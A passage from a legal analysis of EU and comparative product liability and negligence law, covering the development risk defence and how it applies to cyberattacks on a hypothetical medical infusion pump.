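Directive 85/374/EEC governs products that reached the market before 9 December 2026, and a 2024 directive governs later ones. Both make manufacturers liable without fault, so the injured person has to prove only the damage, the defect and the causal link between them.

Discussion of the first directive began around 1970, after the thalidomide scandal, in which a sedative caused severe birth defects. The legislators wrote in the directive's recitals that liability without fault was the only adequate way to share the risks of modern technology fairly. *Product Liability II*, legalguide.ie's collection of case extracts, reprints the recitals.

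Under Article 6 of the 1985 directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect given all the circumstances. These include how the producer presents it, how people could be expected to use it, and when the producer put it into circulation. The injured person need not have bought the product. Ludvigsen and Nagaraja cite a 1960 Danish case in which two hospital patients successfully sued the manufacturer of oxygen machines.

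The Court of Justice applies this test strictly to some medical devices. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), which concerned pacemakers and implantable defibrillators, it held that patients could expect a particularly high level of safety. If a production series has a potential defect, a court may treat any device in that series as defective without proof that the device itself has the fault.

A manufacturer can still escape liability by proving one of the defences in Article 7. Under Article 7(e), known as the development risk defence, it must prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available when the product went into circulation. This defence was meant to avoid discouraging innovation, but the legislators let member states exclude it because some might think it restricted consumer protection too much.

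### Whose knowledge counts

The United Kingdom, then a member state, worded the defence differently in its Consumer Protection Act 1987, making it depend on whether "a producer of products of the same description" might be expected to have discovered the defect. The Commission objected that this turned liability without fault into liability for negligence, because a producer who took its industry's standard precautions could escape liability more easily. The British government replied that the test was objective, but it described the relevant knowledge as what producers of that class could be expected to have.

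In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), the European Court of Justice set a stricter test under Article 7(e). The producer must prove that even the most advanced knowledge accessible when the product went into circulation would not have enabled anyone to discover the defect. The test does not depend on what the producer actually knew, and it is not specifically about the practices and safety standards of the producer's industry.

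The Commission lost the case anyway, because it had not shown that British courts would interpret the Act more generously than the directive allowed.

Ludvigsen and Nagaraja describe the test as the knowledge of the "entire industry", which is too narrow and closer to the British government's version than to the Court's. If laboratories had published the radio attack and no pump manufacturer had read about it, a test based on the pump industry's knowledge could excuse the manufacturer, while the Court's test would not. In practice they would probably still reach the Court's result, because they expect new or extraordinary research to count against the manufacturer.

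Advocate General Giuseppe Tesauro, who advised the Court in the case, thought that even one isolated scientific opinion that a product might be dangerous made the risk foreseeable. The Court did not expressly adopt this view, but an English judge later treated it as the law. The ISO definition of the state of the art refers to consolidated findings. A single published paper could therefore defeat the defence years before it changed what section 17.2 requires.

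Tesauro also gave an example of inaccessible knowledge: research by an academic in Manchuria that appears only in a local Chinese-language journal. Online publication and machine translation have made this example less convincing. The English judge preferred the example of unpublished research kept in a company's own laboratory. By the same reasoning, a criminal's secret knowledge of the attack through the memory chips would not defeat the defence.

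The two standards also concern different kinds of knowledge. To comply with section 17.2, a manufacturer needs to know how to develop secure software, whereas the defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, even if nobody knew how to correct it. If laboratories have demonstrated the radio attack but no usable countermeasure exists, the manufacturer may comply with section 17.2 and still be unable to use the defence. The patient would then win if the court found the pump defective, but courts disagree about whether a product can be defective when nobody could have made it safer.

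### A known risk that nobody could detect in the individual item

In *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (2001), the Queen's Bench Division of the English High Court decided claims by 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions or blood products. The claims concerned infections from March 1988 onwards, and the authorities began screening donations in September 1991. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the infection, but the public did not. The authorities argued that the defence applied where they could not detect the virus in a particular bag.

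Mr Justice Burton rejected this argument, according to the extracts that legalguide.ie reprints. Once people know that a type of product has a certain defect, a producer who keeps supplying it does so at its own risk, even if it cannot tell which items are affected. The defence protects producers only against unknown risks, so it might cover a defect in occasional items once, but not after information about the problem has become accessible.

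The buffer overflow resembles the infected blood because programmers know that some file-reading code contains overflows, just as doctors knew that some bags contained the virus. But an infected bag differed from the other bags, while every copy of the pump's software has the same flaw. The manufacturer could also argue that it knew only of a danger in software generally, whereas the blood authorities knew of a danger in their own product.

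The patient has a simpler argument that does not depend on the comparison. The defence requires proof that the defect was undiscoverable, but fuzz testing or a careful reading of the code could have revealed the overflow on the day of sale. A competent search that misses the defect does not make it undiscoverable, even though the search may satisfy section 17.2.

In deciding whether the blood was defective, Burton also refused to consider whether the authorities could have avoided the infections or what precautions would have cost. He thought that doing so would bring negligence back into a law designed to remove it. The product liability scholar Jane Stapleton had argued in 1994 that the directive rarely required more of manufacturers than negligence law did. Burton wrote that his decision confounded her pessimism.

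That may have been too optimistic, because other English judges held in *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016) and *Gee v DePuy* (2018), both about artificial hips, that avoidability could be relevant. None of these judgments binds courts in EU member states.

Even Burton accepted that a danger might not make a product defective if the public fully knew of it and accepted it. Ludvigsen and Nagaraja describe a similar rule in Danish law, under which a product is not defective if its danger is known and unavoidable. A smoker lost a claim against a tobacco manufacturer on this ground in 2015. Ludvigsen and Nagaraja doubt that the rule would help the manufacturer of a surgical robot, because the public must know the dangers of that particular product. General awareness that criminals can hack computers would not be enough, and the same should apply to a pump.

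### An airbag that went off without a crash

A German car case is closer to the pump because it involves sensors and a failed software fix. On 24 April 2003, two side airbags went off while a man was driving his BMW. He said he had hit a pothole or swerved onto the unpaved edge of the road, and that the airbags had injured his carotid artery and caused a stroke. An expert traced the deployment to hard blows to the underside, which had produced vibrations very similar to those of a crash. The airbag system had worked as designed but reacted to a misleading signal, much as the pump would in the radio attack.

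The appeal court dismissed the claim, partly because it thought the state of the art offered no way to prevent such a misfire. The expert had mentioned ultrasonic sensors around the car that could check for contact with an object before the airbags fired, but the court considered these too elaborate and expensive.

The German Federal Court of Justice overturned that decision on 16 June 2009. *Zur Haftung eines Fahrzeugherstellers für die Fehlauslösung von Airbags* (2009), a bulletin from the German statutory accident insurers (DGUV), reproduces the judgment in full. The judges said that courts must not equate the state of science and technology with industry custom, because an industry's precautions may lag behind technical development. They suspected that the appeal court had made this mistake.

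A manufacturer must take the precautions that the latest science and technology make possible, if they are reasonable given the danger and the cost. The judges limited this duty considerably, although its wording resembles the highest of the three German levels. A safer design generally counts as available only when it is ready for series production, so a manufacturer need not adopt one that exists only on paper or is still being tested.

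This test treats the radio attack much as the stricter reading of section 17.2 does. The pump's design might not be defective for lacking a defence that existed only as a university prototype. But the manufacturer would still have to consider whether the pump was too dangerous to sell, and might have to warn hospitals. The judges held that when a product threatens people's health, a serious suspicion of danger is enough to require a warning.

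The Federal Court also rejected the appeal court's reasons for excusing BMW from giving such a warning. BMW had recalled an earlier model in 1999, after side airbags misfired in Mexico and the United States, and changed the software. The claimant's car, first registered in March 2000, had a further revised version of the software. The appeal court thought BMW could trust that this version had solved the problem, at least until August 2000, when BMW received a federal research report on 692 accidents with suspected airbag faults.

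According to the Federal Court, the defence depended on whether the knowledge had been objectively accessible when the car was put into circulation, not on when BMW received the report. The defence failed if anyone could have discovered the general risk that came with the chosen design, even if the specific flaw was undiscoverable. BMW already knew of that risk from the recall, and its mistaken belief that new software had removed the danger was no defence. The judges did not finally hold BMW liable, but sent the case back for further findings.

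This reasoning excludes the defence for the buffer overflow even if no test could have revealed that particular error. The manufacturer chose to have the pump read files from a network with code that does not automatically check memory limits, and engineers have known the general risk of that design for decades.

The attack through the memory chips is harder to classify. A patient could argue that corrupted memory was a known risk, whatever the cause. If an ordinary check of the stored dose limits would have stopped the attack, the patient could call the missing check the defect, and anyone could have discovered that it was missing. If no available measure would have helped, the defence should succeed.

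### When the hospital does not have to pay

The defence matters more if the manufacturer is the only party a patient can successfully sue. Spanish courts have dealt with this problem in claims over Ala Octa, a liquid from the German company Alamedics that surgeons used to repair detached retinas. Patients suffered eye damage after operations in public hospitals and private clinics.

In November 2020, a regional court in Valladolid allowed one patient's claim over an operation in a public hospital. On 21 December, the Supreme Court decided that patients in such cases had no right to compensation from the public health service (Cueto Pérez, 2022, *Jurisprudencia en el caso ALA OCTA*). In June 2021, the Supreme Court's civil chamber cleared a private clinic of liability, according to the legal scholar Grimalt Servera.

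These decisions concern treatment providers, so they do not settle whether Alamedics could have discovered the defect. A court could clear a hospital that used the product in good faith and still find that the manufacturer had no defence. But if the manufacturer had a defence or could not pay, a patient might get no compensation from either the hospital or the manufacturer.

According to Ludvigsen and Nagaraja, Danish patients can also apply to the Patient Compensation Association, which compensates people for injuries from failures of technical equipment. The patient does not have to prove that an attack caused the failure, and the manufacturer pays nothing. For a patient injured by the attack through the memory chips, such a scheme may be more useful than any product liability claim.

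### Software and cybersecurity under the 2024 directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The original text said after 9 December, while the old directive covered only products from before that date, so a product first sold on 9 December seemed to fall under neither. A correction in May 2026 changed the date to 8 December. Two pumps of the same model can still fall under different directives if the manufacturer supplies one in November 2026 and the other in January 2027.

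The new directive expressly includes software in its definition of a product. A company that sells stand-alone diagnostic software can therefore be liable in the same way as the pump's manufacturer. The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. But if the pump's manufacturer builds a defective component into the pump, including the outdated communications software from another company, it is liable for the damage that component causes. It may be able to recover its losses from the supplier.

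Article 7 of the new directive keeps the old test, under which a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect. A product is now also defective if it lacks the safety that EU or national law requires. Courts must also consider relevant product safety requirements, including cybersecurity requirements that affect safety. A manufacturer would now struggle to argue that a pump's weak security has no bearing on whether the pump is defective.

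The development risk defence is now in Article 11(1)(e). The European Union added "objective" before "state of scientific and technical knowledge", in line with the Court's 1997 judgment. The new wording does not limit this knowledge to one industry.

### Liability for a missing update

Under the 1985 directive, a court looked at the knowledge available when the manufacturer put the product into circulation. The 2024 directive also refers to knowledge available while the product is within the "manufacturer's control", which includes the ability to supply software updates, directly or through somebody else. If the manufacturer can still update a hospital's pump over the network, the pump remains within its control even though the hospital owns it.

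Suppose the manufacturer sells a pump in 2027 and physicists publish the attack through the memory chips in 2033, earlier than in the original example. A software update could block the attack, but the manufacturer does not issue one, and someone uses the attack to kill a patient in 2034. Under the old rules, the manufacturer could argue in its defence that nobody knew of the attack in 2027. That defence would probably fail under the new rules, because the discovery was accessible while the manufacturer still controlled the pump.

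Article 11(1)(e) joins the time of sale and the period of control with "or", so a manufacturer might argue that it need only prove that the defect was undiscoverable at the time of sale. But then the words about control would have almost no effect. If a court counted knowledge from the whole period of control, a discovery made after the patient's death could remove the defence. That would be harsh, so I expect courts to consider only knowledge that was accessible before the injury. The directive does not specify how soon after a discovery a manufacturer must produce an update.

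| Threat | Defence under the 1985 directive | Defence under the 2024 directive, while the manufacturer can supply updates |
|---|---|---|
| Published flaw | No | No |
| Undiscovered buffer overflow | No, because known methods could have revealed it | No, for the same reason |
| Radio attack known from research | No, if the research was accessible at the time of sale | No, and research published after the sale can probably count too |
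| Attack through the memory chips | Yes, unless the defect is a missing check | Probably only until the discovery becomes accessible |

Under another defence, in Article 11(1)(c), a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. Article 11(2) removes this defence if the cause of the defect is within the manufacturer's control and is either software or the lack of an update "necessary to maintain safety". A manufacturer therefore cannot avoid liability by proving that the pump was safe when sold and became unsafe only because attackers developed new methods.

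The articles make a manufacturer liable if a product that it could have updated becomes defective and injures someone, but they do not directly require manufacturers to issue updates. Under Article 7(3), issuing an update does not by itself prove that the earlier version was defective. Without this protection, a cautious company might delay an update for fear of creating evidence against itself.

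A manufacturer may still have control of a pump after announcing the end of support, because the definition of control depends on the *ability* to supply updates. A company that stops writing updates but keeps a working connection to its pumps could still meet that definition. A manufacturer could therefore monitor a pump for the whole "support lifetime" in the MDCG's guidance and still face a claim over the pump afterwards.

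A claimant has three years to start proceedings from when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was liable for it. This helps a family that first believes a nurse's mistake caused the overdose and learns of the attack much later. But the right to compensation generally expires ten years after the product reached the market, unless the injured person has already started proceedings. The limit is 25 years if the injury was slow to appear, which would rarely apply to an overdose.

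In the original example, the physicists make their discovery ten years after the sale. A patient injured after that would probably have no claim under the directive, whatever the state of knowledge, unless the manufacturer had substantially modified the pump in the meantime, which starts a new ten-year period.

### The attacker as a third party

Under Article 13(1) of the 2024 directive, a criminal's role in the patient's death does not reduce or remove the manufacturer's liability if a defect in the product also contributed to the death. The 1985 directive had a similar rule. The patient's family therefore doesn't have to identify the attacker, which is often impossible after a cyberattack. The manufacturer can try to recover the compensation from the attacker under national law.

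The rule helps the family only if the pump was defective. An attacker who breaks open the pump's case and replaces its circuit board may defeat any reasonable design. But if a file sent from another continent can produce a lethal infusion rate, the family has a much stronger argument that the pump lacked the safety people were entitled to expect.

Ludvigsen and Nagaraja exclude attacks by nation states from section 17.2, but Article 13 makes no exception for powerful attackers. The attacker's resources could still affect whether the pump was defective, since few people expect a bedside pump to withstand every technique an intelligence agency has. If the agency used the published flaw, however, its resources would be irrelevant, because an amateur could have used the same flaw.

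Article 13 also covers a third party's failure to act, so a hospital's failure to install an update the manufacturer issued does not reduce the manufacturer's liability for a defective pump. The manufacturer would have a better argument that the pump was no longer defective once the update was available. The directive does not settle this, and the answer may depend on how clearly the manufacturer warned the hospital and how difficult the update was to install. A court may reduce compensation if the injured person was at fault, but a sedated patient is unlikely to be at fault for a problem with the hospital's network.

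### National exceptions to the defence

Patients in some countries can win even if nobody could have discovered the defect. According to Burton's judgment in the blood case, Luxembourg and Finland had excluded the development risk defence by 2001. Under the old directive, Spain excluded it for medicines and food, but not for medical devices such as Ala Octa.

Article 18 of the 2024 directive lets member states keep existing exclusions of the defence if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. A state may also introduce a new exclusion, but only for specific categories of products and only if it shows that the exclusion is proportionate and serves the public interest. It must normally wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion. A state could use this power to remove the defence for devices that keep patients alive.

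If it did, a patient injured through the pump's memory chips could recover compensation there and lose the same claim in a neighbouring country. The patient would still have to show that the pump was defective. Section 17.2 would be the same in both countries, because the MDR applies directly throughout the EU.

The 2024 directive, by contrast, depends on national legislation, which member states must have in force by 9 December 2026. If a state misses the deadline, a patient generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company, but national courts must still interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible.

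### Using section 17.2 in a claim

Suppose the manufacturer can prove it followed good practice. It modelled the threats, paid independent testers and ran a fuzzer for several weeks, and a notified body certified the pump. Everyone missed the buffer overflow, and an attacker used it to give a patient a fatal dose. The manufacturer complied with section 17.2 under the industry-knowledge reading.

The certificate and test records are relevant evidence because Article 7 requires courts to consider safety requirements, but they are not a complete defence. Article 11(1)(d) protects a manufacturer only if the defect is due to compliance with legal requirements, and no law required the overflow. The development risk defence also fails, because known methods could have revealed the flaw.

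The manufacturer's best argument is that the pump was not defective, because nobody is entitled to expect software without errors. This is reasonable, but patients may be entitled to expect that one error in reading a file will not kill them. I think the family would probably win if the pump had no independent limit on the infusion rate, but the result would be much less certain if the attacker had to defeat several separate safeguards.

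A breach of section 17.2 would make the family's case easier. Under Article 10(2) of the European Union's 2024 directive, a court must presume that a product is defective if the claimant proves that it does not comply with mandatory safety requirements intended to protect against the risk of the damage that occurred. The manufacturer can then try to prove that the pump was not defective.

The manufacturer might object that section 17.2 regulates software development, whereas the presumption depends on whether the *product* complies. This objection is fairly weak, because the MDR requires the device itself to meet the Annex I requirements. For the presumption to apply, the breach must also relate to the harm. The family could rely on a failure to test the code that reads dose-limit files if the attack came through such a file, but not on a failure to check the translations in the pump's menus.

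Proving a breach used to be difficult because the manufacturer held most of the evidence. Ludvigsen and Nagaraja note that a Danish patient initially has no access to design documents, although the MDR allows a regulator to pass on information in some circumstances. Under Article 9 of the 2024 directive, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets, once the claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court must presume that the pump was defective, though the manufacturer can again rebut the presumption.

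The family must also show that the defect caused the death. Ludvigsen and Nagaraja describe two Danish Supreme Court cases that show how uncertain indirect proof can be. In 1939, a cattle owner won because only the animals that had eaten the defendant's treacle died. In 2003, a rose grower lost. The abnormal growth had stopped after a change of peat, but the court did not accept this as proof that the peat had caused the problem.

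Under the 2024 directive, a court must presume the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect. A fatal overdose is typical of a flaw that lets an outsider control the infusion rate. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect, the causal link or both, the court must presume whichever remains unproved once the claimant shows that it is likely. This could help the claimant if the attacker had deleted the pump's logs.

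The disagreement about section 17.2 therefore affects who bears the burden of proof. Suppose carmakers already use software that would have stopped the radio attack, but no pump manufacturer does. If section 17.2 requires only what the pump industry knows and expects, the family cannot use the missing software to prove a breach and must prove in another way that the pump was unsafe. If it requires the best available techniques, the missing software may be a breach, and the manufacturer would then have to prove that its pump was safe enough without it.

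## Negligence and the limits of following industry practice

A patient who cannot rely on product liability law, perhaps because its ten-year period has run out, may still be able to sue the pump's manufacturer for negligence if national time limits allow. The patient must then show that the manufacturer owed a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable manufacturer would have, and that this carelessness caused the injury.

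Manufacturers often defend their conduct by saying the rest of their industry did the same. The limit Ludvigsen and Nagaraja place on section 17.2 resembles that defence. Courts have been fairly willing to excuse ignorance shared by a whole profession, but much less willing to excuse a profession that knew of a danger and set its standards too low.

### Tugs without radios

In March 1928, the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were each towing three coal barges from Virginia to New York. They passed a sheltered anchorage in fair weather and met a gale the next day, and each tug lost its last barge. Four other tows had taken shelter, partly because of a mild forecast, and the weather bureau broadcast a stronger warning the evening before the gale. The masters of the *Montrose* and the *Hooper* heard neither broadcast because their personal radio sets were not working. Only one company on that coast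 supplied its tugs with radios.

In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the Second Circuit, a US federal appeals court, held the tugs' owner liable. Judge Learned Hand accepted that reasonable prudence is usually the same as common prudence, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. A suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, and it greatly protected barges that manoeuvred poorly in storms.

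Hand did not need this principle to decide the case, because he also found that there was no settled custom, since some tugs carried radios and others did not. Later courts applied the principle where a custom did exist. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), listed in Go Syfert's database entry on later citations of *The T.J. Hooper*, a Washington State court held eye doctors negligent for not testing a patient for glaucoma, even though their profession did not routinely test people under 40.

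This reasoning would help a patient injured by the radio attack if another industry already used a cheap defence against it. But every tug master knew about storms, so the case does not settle what a manufacturer must do about a danger its industry has not noticed.

### Keeping up with developing knowledge

In *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968), an English factory worker died of cancer of the scrotum after mineral oil had soaked his clothes every day for years. The factory knew of the risk but neither warned its workers nor arranged regular medical examinations. The parties in *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011) still accepted Mr Justice Swanwick's test for such cases, which the UK Supreme Court's judgment quotes in full.

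Under this test, an employer may follow a recognised practice that has long caused no mishap, unless common sense or newer knowledge shows that it is clearly bad. When knowledge is developing, the employer must keep reasonably abreast of it and "not be too slow to apply it". An employer with above-average knowledge may have to take more than the usual precautions. It must also weigh the likelihood and seriousness of injury against the effectiveness, cost and inconvenience of precautions.

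Swanwick was writing about employers, but his test suits a manufacturer deciding how far to follow its competitors. If one of the pump manufacturer's engineers has read the research on radio attacks and reported it, the company cannot rely on its competitors' ignorance. A company that avoided such research would not be keeping abreast of developing knowledge.

Mr Justice Mustill was more sympathetic to defendants in *Thompson v Smiths Shiprepairers* (1984), a case about deafness among shipyard workers. He thought that industry practice influences the standard of care, "although not decisively", even when an employer is accused of failing to seek out knowledge. He also thought that courts should be slow to blame an employer for not "ploughing a lone furrow". Of these cases, this one comes closest to Ludvigsen and Nagaraja's limit.

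*Baker* shows how much protection an official standard can give. Mrs Baker suffered slight hearing loss after 18 years in a knitting factory at about 85 decibels. A 1972 government code of practice set the limit at 90. The Court of Appeal thought employers could have used modest mathematics to work out the risk below 90 decibels from a British Standard published in July 1976. The Supreme Court reversed that decision by three votes to two and restored the trial judge's, according to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2011).

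The trial judge had held that an ordinary employer could rely on the code until a consultation document published in 1987 made the terms of a new European directive generally known. But he found that two companies in larger groups had understood the risk by early 1983. He would have held them liable from 1985, allowing them two years to act.

Mrs Baker had also relied on a statutory duty to keep workplaces "safe" so far as reasonably practicable. The majority judged safety by the general knowledge and standards of the time. A manufacturer could cite this as an example of judges limiting an undefined statutory standard to what was known at the time. But the employers had followed an official code with a numerical limit, and no official code allows pump manufacturers to ignore false sensor readings.

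### An invisible crack in a glass ampoule

On 13 October 1947, two men had minor operations at a hospital in Chesterfield, and the spinal anaesthetic left both paralysed from the waist down. The hospital stored the sealed glass ampoules of anaesthetic in phenol, a disinfectant, which had seeped in through cracks too fine to see. The anaesthetist, Dr Graham, knew that a cracked ampoule would be extremely dangerous and had inspected each one, but competent anaesthetists did not then know that invisible cracks could let phenol in.

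In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), the England and Wales Court of Appeal rejected the men's claims. Lord Justice Denning wrote, "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles." A leading textbook had warned against a similar storage practice in 1951, and he thought that a hospital that continued the practice after that warning could be found negligent.

Adding a strong dye to the phenol would have revealed the leak at almost no cost, and some hospitals did this. Hand had treated the use of radios by some tugs as evidence that the others were too slack, but Lord Justice Somervell refused to infer negligence from the use of dye elsewhere. Dr Graham had never heard of the precaution and had no reason to think that his inspections were inadequate. So negligence law may not require even a very cheap precaution from someone who has no reason to take it.

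The attack through the pump's memory chips is like the invisible cracks, so failing to foresee it would not be negligent. The result is less certain if the manufacturer carelessly left out an ordinary check for corrupted dose limits. The main question for Denning was whether the consequence fell within the risk that the carelessness had created. Someone had probably jolted the ampoules, but the foreseeable result was some wasted anaesthetic. Leaving out the check, by contrast, creates a foreseeable risk of an overdose, which is the harm the patient suffered. The manufacturer could reply, also citing Denning, that someone else's unforeseeable act breaks the chain of causation.

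Negligence law does not require a professional to read everything. In *Crawford v Charing Cross Hospital* (1953), the Court of Appeal excused an anaesthetist who had missed an article in *The Lancet* about the danger of a procedure, though ignoring a series of warnings could be negligent. The development risk defence is stricter, because one accessible paper may be enough to defeat it.

### Asbestos and grey teeth in New Jersey

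American courts have also considered whether a manufacturer should pay for a danger that nobody could have discovered. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982), the New Jersey Supreme Court dealt with six cases brought by workers exposed to asbestos, or by their survivors. Some of the exposure dated from the 1930s. The manufacturers said that doctors did not recognise the danger of insulation products until the 1960s. This was disputed, but the judges assumed it was true and still refused to allow the defence.

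The judges called the state of the art "a negligence defense", because manufacturers use it to explain why they were not to blame. But the workers were suing under strict liability, which depends on whether the product was reasonably safe. The judges preferred to spread the cost of injuries among everyone who made or bought the products. They also doubted that juries could decide what scientists might have discovered decades earlier.

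They argued that the state of the art at any time depends partly on how much an industry spends on safety research. If manufacturers must pay for harm from dangers they failed to discover, they have a reason to spend more. Ludvigsen and Nagaraja's limit could have the opposite effect, by rewarding a device industry that spent little on research into attacks.

Two years later, in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), the New Jersey Supreme Court heard a claim by Carol Ann Feldman, whose teeth had turned grey after she took the antibiotic Declomycin as a small child. The manufacturer said that it had not known of this side effect. The court overturned a verdict for the company, but limited the duty to warn to dangers that a manufacturer knew or should have known about from reasonably obtainable information. The judges wrote that a warning of an unknowable danger "warns one of nothing",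 and they declined to extend the court's *Beshada* ruling to every product.

The standard in *Feldman* is still demanding. A manufacturer must have an expert's knowledge of its field and keep up with scientific advances, and where public health is at stake it may have to seek out information on how people use its product. Complaints from ordinary users can put it on notice, as can research. A 1959 article had reported dark teeth in 40 of 50 children who took massive doses of a related drug for cystic fibrosis. The company's expert objected that only controlled studies could have proved that Declomycin had the same effect. But the judges cited decisions requiring manufacturers to warn before researchers had definitively established cause and effect. Those decisions set a lower threshold than the "consolidated findings" in the ISO definition of the state of the art.

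*Beshada* still applies to asbestos. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey continued to bar the defence for asbestos manufacturers in *In re Asbestos Litigation* (1986). The New Jersey Supreme Court drew on *Beshada* again in *Arthur G. Whelan v. Armstrong International, Inc* (2020), a dispute about replacement parts.

These cases are only a loose guide to section 17.2, because they treat the state of the art as a possible excuse, whereas the MDR requires manufacturers to follow it. But the New Jersey Supreme Court repeated in *Feldman* that the phrase covers more than an industry's common practice, and also includes other designs that were practical and technically possible at the time. That definition is close to the stricter reading of section 17.2.

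### Carelessness in Danish law

Under Danish law, according to Ludvigsen and Nagaraja, the patient must prove carelessness (*culpa*), measurable damage and an "adequate" causal link, meaning one close enough to justify liability. Judges traditionally compared the defendant with a sensible head of a household, but they now look increasingly at whether the defendant broke legal or other rules of conduct. No Danish court had applied this standard to the manufacturer of a surgical robot when Ludvigsen and Nagaraja wrote.

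Danish courts expect more of professionals. In a 2010 case, a fire broke out after a company had installed defective ventilation equipment. The company was liable because it was a professional and knew of the defect. Ludvigsen and Nagaraja infer that once attackers are known to be able to alter a robot's instructions, hijack its controls or falsify its sensor readings, the manufacturer must make every attempt to reduce the danger and be able to prove that it did.

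Requiring "every attempt" is much stricter than their limit on section 17.2. The radio attack falsifies a sensor reading, so on their account of *culpa* the manufacturer would have to address it even if no competitor did. The requirement also goes further than Swanwick's test, under which an employer may reject a precaution that costs too much for the protection it gives.

Breaking a rule is clear evidence of negligence. Ludvigsen and Nagaraja say that Denmark has no special law on attacks against robots for a manufacturer to break, but they also conclude that breaching the MDR's security obligations would effectively support a claim. The second statement is more convincing because the MDR applies directly in Denmark. A broad reading of section 17.2 would therefore make negligence easier to prove. Under a narrow reading, the patient could still argue that the manufacturer had been negligent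 in some other way.

The patient's main problem is often getting evidence. Danish judges can presume that the defendant was careless if the defendant holds all the evidence, though they rarely do so. They can also apply a stricter standard of care. In 1957, the Supreme Court held an amusement park liable after the back of a seat gave way on a ride and a 14-year-old girl fell out. She had put no unusual strain on the seat, so it was not strong enough for its purpose. A patient could similarly argue that a pump is not secure enough for a hospital if it lets an attacker deliver a lethal dose.

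A careless manufacturer can still avoid liability if taking care would not have prevented the harm. Somali pirates captured a Danish company's ship whose captain had not increased the watch or taught the crew to use the alarms. In 2011 the court found carelessness but no liability, because the pirates would have taken the ship anyway. A pump manufacturer that relies on this argument may have to reveal its defences in detail, which gives the patient's experts something to criticise. Ludvigsen and Nagaraja do not think vague remarks about hackers' new techniques would be enough.

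They consider attacks over the hospital's network the hardest to blame on a manufacturer, because the hospital controls the network. The manufacturer could defend itself by proving that the hospital's breach of security rules caused the attack or made it much more likely. But if the pump accepts any dose-limit file without checking where it came from, the weakness is in the pump as well.

### Overwhelming attacks

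In very unusual situations, a Danish defendant can rely on *force majeure*, an overwhelming event for which it is not responsible. Ludvigsen and Nagaraja think this could cover attacks by states or terrorists. Their example is malware like Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and became public in 2010. They say no one can reasonably expect a manufacturer to withstand such an attack.

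They make an exception for terrorist attacks that are simple and easy to prevent. The same exception should apply when a state exploits the published flaw in the pump's communications software. *Force majeure* therefore gives little support for excluding all state attackers from section 17.2. Which attacks count as overwhelming also changes as ordinary criminals acquire better tools.

### Estimating the risk of a flaw nobody has found

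Hand later expressed the balance between risk and precaution as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is negligent for omitting a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of that harm. Courts rarely do the calculation, but the formula shows why a manufacturer can have a duty to look for flaws it does not know about.

Suppose the pump's manufacturer is deciding whether to fuzz-test the code that reads dose-limit files. All the figures below are invented.

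| Quantity | Invented figure |
|---|---|
| Chance that the code contains an exploitable buffer overflow | 30% |
| Chance that attackers use such a flaw against patients while the pumps are in service | 2% |
| Harm from the attack | €20 million (five deaths at €4 million each) |
| Share of such flaws that four weeks of fuzz testing would find | 80% |
| Cost of the testing and repairs | €40,000 |

The 30% figure comes from experience with similar code. Suppose testers examined 40 such file-reading programs and found an exploitable overflow in 12 of them. The manufacturer can apply that rate to its own pump without knowing of any particular flaw in it.

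Without testing, the expected harm is 0.30 × 0.02 × €20 million, or €120,000. Testing reduces the chance that a flaw remains from 30% to 6%, which lowers the expected harm to €24,000. Testing costs €40,000 and prevents €96,000 of expected harm, so a manufacturer that skipped it would be negligent under Hand's formula, whatever its competitors did.

The manufacturer can also use the formula to decide when to stop testing. If another four weeks of testing at the same price would find half of the remaining flaws, it would prevent only €12,000 of expected harm, so the manufacturer could reasonably stop. But if the chance of an attack rose from 2% to 10%, the same testing would prevent €60,000 of expected harm and be worth its cost. More capable attackers can raise the standard of care even if the pump and the testing methods stay the same.

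The chance of an attack is the least reliable estimate, but the manufacturer does not need a precise number. The first round of testing is worthwhile if that chance is above about 0.8%, so the manufacturer only has to judge whether it is likely to be.

The method fails for the attack through the memory chips. On the day of sale, there are no similar cases from which to estimate its probability, so any figure would be arbitrary. The manufacturer also cannot work out the cost of a test that nobody knows how to design. It can still estimate the value of checking the stored dose limits for ordinary memory faults, and that check may happen to stop the attack too.

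### The three standards compared

The same pump can pass one legal test and fail another, because the tests differ on whose knowledge counts and who bears the burden of proof.

| | Section 17.2 of Annex I | Negligence | Development risk defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose knowledge counts | Disputed: what the device industry knows, or the best techniques available on the market | What a reasonable professional would know, plus anything more the manufacturer actually knew | The most advanced accessible knowledge, in any field |
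| At what date | When the manufacturer develops and manufactures the software | When the manufacturer acted or failed to act, including after the sale | When the product went into circulation; under the 2024 directive, also while the manufacturer controls it |
| Weight of industry practice | Disputed: it sets the level, or is only evidence of it | Persuasive but not conclusive | Not a defence in itself |
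| Who must prove it | The manufacturer, to show compliance; a patient who relies on a breach must prove the breach | The patient, though Danish courts can reverse the burden | The manufacturer |
| Consequence | Breach can lead to loss of the certificate or action by the authorities, and helps a patient prove a claim | Carelessness that causes injury leads to compensation | Success frees the manufacturer from liability for a defective product |

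## Which threats to medical devices were really unknown

A rule that excuses manufacturers for threats unknown to their industry matters only if the industry is really unaware of them. In the best-known cases of insecure medical devices, someone had usually published the weakness, or a very similar one, years before a manufacturer or regulator acted.

Most of these cases come from the United States and predate the MDR, so they can't show that anyone breached section 17.2. They are still good evidence of who could have known what, and when.

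### Implanted heart devices

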